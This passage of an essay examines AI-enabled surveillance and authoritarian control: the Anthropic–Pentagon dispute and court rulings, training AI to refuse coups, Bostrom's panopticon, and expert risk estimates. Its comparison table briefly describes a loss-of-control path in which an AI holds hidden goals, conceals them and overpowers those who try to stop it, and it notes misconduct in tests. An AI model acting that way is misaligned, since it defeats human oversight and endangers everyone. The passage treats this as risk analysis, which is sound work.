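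Five searches in two and a half years would frighten few people. The legal gap matters more with AI, which can combine purchased records of people's movements, browsing and contacts into a file on each person. A government could build these files on a whole country without a judge's approval.

### What AI companies forbid

When the law lets a government collect the data, an AI company can still refuse to let its models analyse it. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit certain kinds of surveillance and covert influence campaigns, and they close accounts that break these rules. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with software for monitoring social media. The users said the software sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities.

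The case also shows the limits of such rules. OpenAI's investigators thought the monitoring tool itself ran on a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI could stop helping with the programming, but nobody could switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. A company's rules work best against customers who depend on its servers, and even then the company must be able to see what they are doing.

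### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The hardest test of a company's rules came when its customer was its own government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let these agencies use Claude for work it forbade to ordinary customers, such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations.

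That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei gave the example of the government buying Americans' data without a warrant.

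An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Pentagon officials said this made them doubt that Claude would keep working when they needed it. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to how they had used Claude.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use a wartime production law to compel it. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the first treated it as a danger.

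Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day a senior Pentagon official, who had just written a memo calling Anthropic hostile, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "I think we are very close here."

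Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March the judge in California, Rita Lin (2026), suspended the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. In the other case, the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation. Anthropic had told that court that losing contracts could cost the company hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

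The two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do so. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or read what officials typed into it.

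On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The majority held that motive did not matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to the point about access, which was that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

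Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, and that Congress had not meant it to apply to a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, so the September ruling stood. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

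### A supplier's veto or a state without limits

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about democracy, which is that Americans elected the president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful operations. Pentagon officials also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its rules only if they called for permission in real time, which could be dangerous in a war. A company able to stop a tyrant this way could also use that power against an elected government it merely disliked.

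The opposite danger is a state whose suppliers cannot refuse any lawful request. Lawfulness is a weak limit where agencies can legally buy what they would need a warrant to seize, and where the executive often decides for itself, in secret, what the law allows. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite.

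Anthropic's veto was also limited. The company could not technically enforce its two restrictions or see whether officials obeyed them. The Pentagon could hire another company, so suppliers could block a use only if they all refused it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break. It later said it had added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

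I think the Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, and even the California court agreed that it could. Punishing the company it dropped is harder to defend. If the September ruling survives, a company that sets limits risks losing far more than the contract, and other companies may drop their own limits out of fear, without being asked. Congress could settle much of the argument by requiring warrants for purchased data and writing limits on autonomous weapons into law, so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary would decide alone.

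### Could AI refuse to help seize power?

Contracts restrict only the customers who comply with them. Training can go further, because a model that refuses a task does so even when its maker cannot see the request. Forethought proposes training AI systems not to help with coups, and the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. The aim is for AI systems to refuse such orders, much as the soldiers in Moscow refused to storm the parliament in 1991.

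Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to stop an AI from helping people seize power illegitimately. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has historically required. It says Claude should never help any person or group gain an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means such as elections, whether courts and a free press can still check that power, and whether they are acting openly.

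These tests work well for a general who plans a secret coup, but less well in a crisis. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He was the elected president, he acted openly, and the constitution allows martial law in an emergency. The Assembly voted to end it within hours, but the Constitutional Court did not remove him until April. An AI system helping to deploy the troops would have had minutes to judge whether the order was lawful, which took the court four months. The court later gave some of the credit for the outcome to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly, and nobody has proposed training an AI to behave that way.

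Having the AI follow the written law would be simpler than relying on its own sense of legitimacy, but a dictator can change the law. Relying on the AI's judgment gives it a kind of veto over governments, which is worse than a company's veto if the AI is misaligned. A careful plotter could also split the work into requests that look harmless. Police might ask for a list of phone numbers to be matched to addresses because they are looking for a kidnapped child, or because they are looking for people who attended a protest.

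The people who control a model can usually remove its refusals by training it further. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-purpose models, and the company makes specialised ones too. American law may now discourage such refusals as well. The D.C. Circuit cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had stopped it from performing some government tasks, as part of the case for excluding it. By that reasoning, a developer could count as a supply chain risk just for training a model to refuse an illegitimate order.

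### The case for watching everyone

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom questions the assumption behind the argument so far, that less surveillance is safer. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it unless that civilisation is far better than ours at preventing misuse. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials.

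Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would miss 80, and 80 nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe. Ordinary policing would not be nearly enough, because it mostly punishes people afterwards.

Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings and alerts officers when somebody seems to be making a weapon. He argues that if a black ball exists, the choice may be between such a system and the end of civilisation. But he does not recommend building it now, and he accepts that it could help a despot.

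The system would have every ability that the laws in this chapter are meant to deny governments. It would also raise many false alarms, which the authorities could hardly ignore when a single missed threat might destroy a city. Bostrom suggests that governments might develop the ability but use it only if they had to. That would limit the harm in the meantime, but whoever took power next would also be able to turn the system on.

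How much governments would need to watch people depends largely on what the dangerous technology requires. If it needs rare materials or special equipment, governments can guard those instead, as they do with enriched uranium. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise check whether a customer is asking for part of a deadly virus. If the technology needed only a laptop and kitchen supplies, governments would have nothing to watch except people, and the limits on that surveillance would have to hold for as long as anyone knew how to make the weapon.

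## How does the risk compare with other harms from AI?

Bostrom's panopticon would make it harder for one person to destroy a city, but it would also help a government control everyone who lives there. To compare these dangers, we need to know roughly how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Experts have made estimates, but they answered different questions about different periods, and none of the questions was specifically about control through fear.

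### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The broadest comparison is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these specialists, 214 completed every round.

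The study divided the risks into 24 categories, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each category, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this first assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts.

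On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe without new measures at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities (AI that is good at things like deception, hacking and weapons design), 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0 percent for power centralisation. With new measures, these figures fell to about 12, 12 and 11 percent, and the figure for misaligned AI fell from about 17 to 9 percent. Disinformation, surveillance and influence, the category closest to the subject here, was between 5 and 10 percent with new measures, since every risk stayed above 5 percent and only five others stayed above 10.

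The order of the top three risks means little because the margins of error largely overlap, running from 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralisation and from 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities. The raters also differed, as 80 of the experts claimed to know about power centralisation and 120 about dangerous capabilities.

In a separate question, all the experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that worried them most. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8 percent of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent) and disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1 percent). By this measure, experts worry about concentrated power and mass manipulation nearly as much as about weapons.

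An 18 percent chance of catastrophe within five years is extremely high, and there are reasons to think it is an overestimate. People who study a risk tend to be worried about it, and the most worried may be the most willing to fill in a long survey. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Part of that gap comes from how catastrophe was defined, because one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people, while the Delphi study could count one that killed just over one million, or none.

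### What counted as a catastrophe

The Delphi study classed a risk as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused political harm on the scale of "authoritarian lock-in" or a "total surveillance state". According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts who foresaw several kinds of harm had to use the highest level that applied.

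The financial threshold for a catastrophe is low, at $100 billion, or about $12.50 for each person alive. In 2017 Russian military hackers released malicious software called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, so ten attacks like that would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. An expert who gave power centralisation 18 points might have been thinking of a world dictatorship or of a very expensive monopoly, and readers can't tell which from the average. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in may be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

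The political thresholds are also uneven. A total surveillance state would count as catastrophic, but the scale puts "authoritarian takeover" one level lower, at severe, even though a takeover could be just as bad for the people living under it. The severe level also includes the near-total suppression of rights for up to millions of people, which would probably cover the repression in Xinjiang.

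None of the 24 categories matches control through fear. The definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* show why:

- Power centralisation is largely about who gets the wealth and other benefits of AI. A company that made its owners enormously rich would fit this category without frightening anyone.
- Disinformation, surveillance and influence includes malicious surveillance, censorship and propaganda, but also foreign meddling in elections. The definition does not mention punishment, and surveillance without punishment frightens few people for long.
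- An AI that ruled people for its own ends would belong under misalignment.

One expert mentioned the Uyghurs as an example of unfair discrimination, which is another category. Adding up these categories would not produce an estimate for control through fear, because they overlap and all include many other harms.

### Guesses about tyranny that lasts

In his 2008 chapter, Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours quotes his estimates under other assumptions. He gave 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never fell and 25 percent if it fell to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, he gave 3 percent if parents remained free to decide how to use it and 10 percent if governments regulated it extensively.

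80,000 Hours made its own calculation in around 2024, covering roughly the next century. It multiplied three rough guesses:

25% (technology makes permanent rule possible) × 25% (someone tries it) × 5% (they succeed) ≈ 0.3%.

This is closer to Caplan's estimate than it looks, because his 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, comes to about 0.5 percent per century. But the two estimates cover slightly different outcomes, since 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. The charity rates the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because the outcome requires several unlikely steps and because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it.

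The last of the three guesses, the chance of success, matters most and has the least evidence. If it were 50 percent instead of 5, the total would be about 3 percent. 80,000 Hours chose a low number partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight back, so the estimate depends on people taking the danger seriously.

Saeri and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was roughly 3 percent. The participants with the best forecasting records gave about 0.4 percent, which is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate for permanent tyranny.

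*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI researchers' answers to a vaguer question. In late 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share said this about dangerous groups having engineered viruses and other powerful tools, and 79 percent said it about the manipulation of public opinion.

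The survey measured concern, which depends on both how likely researchers thought a scenario was and how bad it would be, so the tie does not mean they thought the two dangers equally likely. A researcher could be very concerned about dictators because they already use AI, and just as concerned about viruses because a single success could kill millions. The answers show that most AI researchers take control by dictators seriously, but they cannot be turned into a probability.

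None of these estimates covers the case between Xinjiang and a permanent world government, in which AI helps a national regime stay in power for a generation or two.

### Six dangers compared

The table compares three scales of control with three other dangers from AI. An unproven step is something that would have to happen for AI to cause harm on that scale, but that nobody has yet seen. The number of unproven steps is a matter of judgment, since someone else could split one step into two.

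| Danger | Evidence so far | People affected | Could people undo it? | Unproven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local repression | Leaked files and witnesses document it in Xinjiang | Thousands to millions | Another government could end it, but not restore lives or lost years | None |
| National control for a generation | Dictators have managed it without AI, and facial recognition seems to reduce some protest | Millions to 1.4 billion | Probably, but with more difficulty than in the past | Two: AI reliably finds dissenters across a country; police or machines reliably punish them |
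| Permanent global control | Only arguments | Everyone, including future generations | No | Four: both steps above; tyranny spreads to every country; AI preserves its rulers' aims for centuries |
| Engineered pandemic | Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions, but none is known to have started with AI's help | Up to billions | The outbreak would end, but the dead would stay dead | Two: AI helps someone make and release a deadly virus that spreads; vaccines and other defences come too late |
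| Cyberattacks | Criminals and governments already use AI in attacks | Up to many millions | Mostly, because engineers can repair the systems | One: an attack cuts off power, water or payments across a large area for weeks |
| Loss of control of AI | Misconduct in tests and a few small incidents outside them | Possibly everyone | Possibly not | Three: an AI has lasting goals of its own; it hides them; it can overpower anyone who tries to stop it |

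A danger that requires only a few steps can still be unlikely if those steps are hard. For example, four steps that each have a 50 percent chance would all happen about 6 percent of the time, while two steps that each have a 10 percent chance would both happen only 1 percent of the time.

The first step towards an engineered pandemic is hard without help. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but it had used a strain meant for animal vaccines and nobody died. Competent advice might have corrected that mistake, though the cult would still have needed to obtain a dangerous strain and grow it. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to someone making biological weapons.

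AI has gone further in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to steal information from about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work and a few of the attempts succeeding. A cyberattack that caused a long nationwide blackout would be far more harmful, but engineers could start restoring power straight away, whereas a population under a secure dictatorship might have no way to begin recovering.

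The table also doesn't show how much of each harm AI would cause. Sania and colleagues stress that AI does not create authoritarian practices, and China's government might have detained many Uyghurs without it. The estimates for pandemics and cyberattacks have the same problem, because people can cause both without AI. Loss of control is the only harm in the table that requires AI.

Of the three scales of control, local repression has the most evidence and permanent global control the least. The national case relies on fewer unproven steps than the global one and has better historical evidence, since regimes such as North Korea's have already lasted for generations. It is still unclear how much longer or more tightly such a regime could rule with AI.

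### A harm now or a harm without end

One way to compare a present harm with an unlikely future one is to count the years people would spend living under it, then multiply by the chance that it happens. The repression in Xinjiang has affected about 13 million people for roughly ten years, or 130 million person-years. A world regime that ruled eight billion people for 1,000 years would account for eight trillion. If the chance of such a regime were 0.3 percent, the expected harm would be

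0.003 × 8 trillion = 24 billion person-years,

or about 185 times as much as in Xinjiang so far.

This comparison isn't decisive, because the 0.3 percent is the product of three guesses. If each guess were ten times too high, the true chance would be a thousand times smaller and the expected harm would be 24 million person-years, less than a fifth of the figure for Xinjiang. Current evidence can't rule out errors that large.

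Counting person-years also gives equal weight to very different lives. A year in a camp is worse than a year of being careful what you say on the phone, and the count doesn't measure how either compares with dying. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that permanent totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. Others would much prefer life under dictatorship to no life at all, so they would rank tyranny and pandemics differently.

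Counting years also understates the harm done by short-lived, murderous regimes. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of its people.

Reducing the chance of the thousand-year regime from 0.3 to 0.29 percent would prevent 800 million expected person-years of oppression, more than six times the total for Xinjiang so far. But nobody could tell whether a given law or campaign had achieved that, whereas a lawyer who gets one detainee released can see the result. People who are suffering now also have a claim to help that does not depend on calculations about the distant future.

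The national case avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose AI added 10 percentage points to the chance that a dictatorship over 100 million people would last another fifty years. The expected harm would be 500 million person-years of dictatorship, and the estimate does not assume a world government or an AI that stays faithful for centuries. For a country of 1.4 billion, the figure would be seven billion. The 10-point increase is invented, but errors in estimating it are likely to be smaller than errors in estimating the odds of permanent world rule, because researchers can study dozens of past dictatorships.

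For this reason, national control probably deserves more attention than permanent control. Measures against it, such as limits on police use of facial recognition, warrant requirements for purchased data and rules that keep people in charge of weapons, would also make local repression harder. They would help prevent permanent control too, since a regime that hadn't secured its own country would be very unlikely to control the world.

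### How one danger could lead to another

These dangers could cause one another, so the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how often they would happen together. Using the Delphi figures of 18.0, 21.0 and 21.5 percent, that chance would be 21.5 percent if the three catastrophes coincided as often as possible, about 49 percent if they were independent, and 60.5 percent if they never coincided. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated, and they did not ask experts for a combined figure. Their categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability.

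Fear of other harms from AI could lead people to accept surveillance that governments could later use to control them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent extreme suffering, describes a future in which governments need more surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, but gradually use it for other purposes. Something like the first step happened in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the NSA began to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it, so a government can lose such powers while courts, newspapers and elections still work.

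Repression can also make other disasters worse. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19. A government that used AI to read every message could have found his warning within seconds. Doctors who expected to be punished for such warnings might not send them, and an engineered virus would then have more time to spread before anyone outside the hospital knew about it.

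A regime that replaced its police with machines would also give hackers, as well as a misaligned AI, a single system to take over.

Some protections against one danger increase another. Allowing only a few companies to hold the most capable models would make it harder for terrorists to use them, but a government would have fewer companies to take over or intimidate, and citizens would have weaker tools. Releasing the models to everyone would make it easier for terrorists to use them. Encryption protects dissidents from the police, but 80,000 Hours points out that it also hides criminals.

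Other measures involve less of a trade-off. 80,000 Hours suggests that advanced protective equipment could make it harder to threaten people with biological weapons. Good masks in hospitals, shops and power stations would slow the spread of an engineered virus regardless of who made it, and governments could stockpile them without monitoring people's messages.
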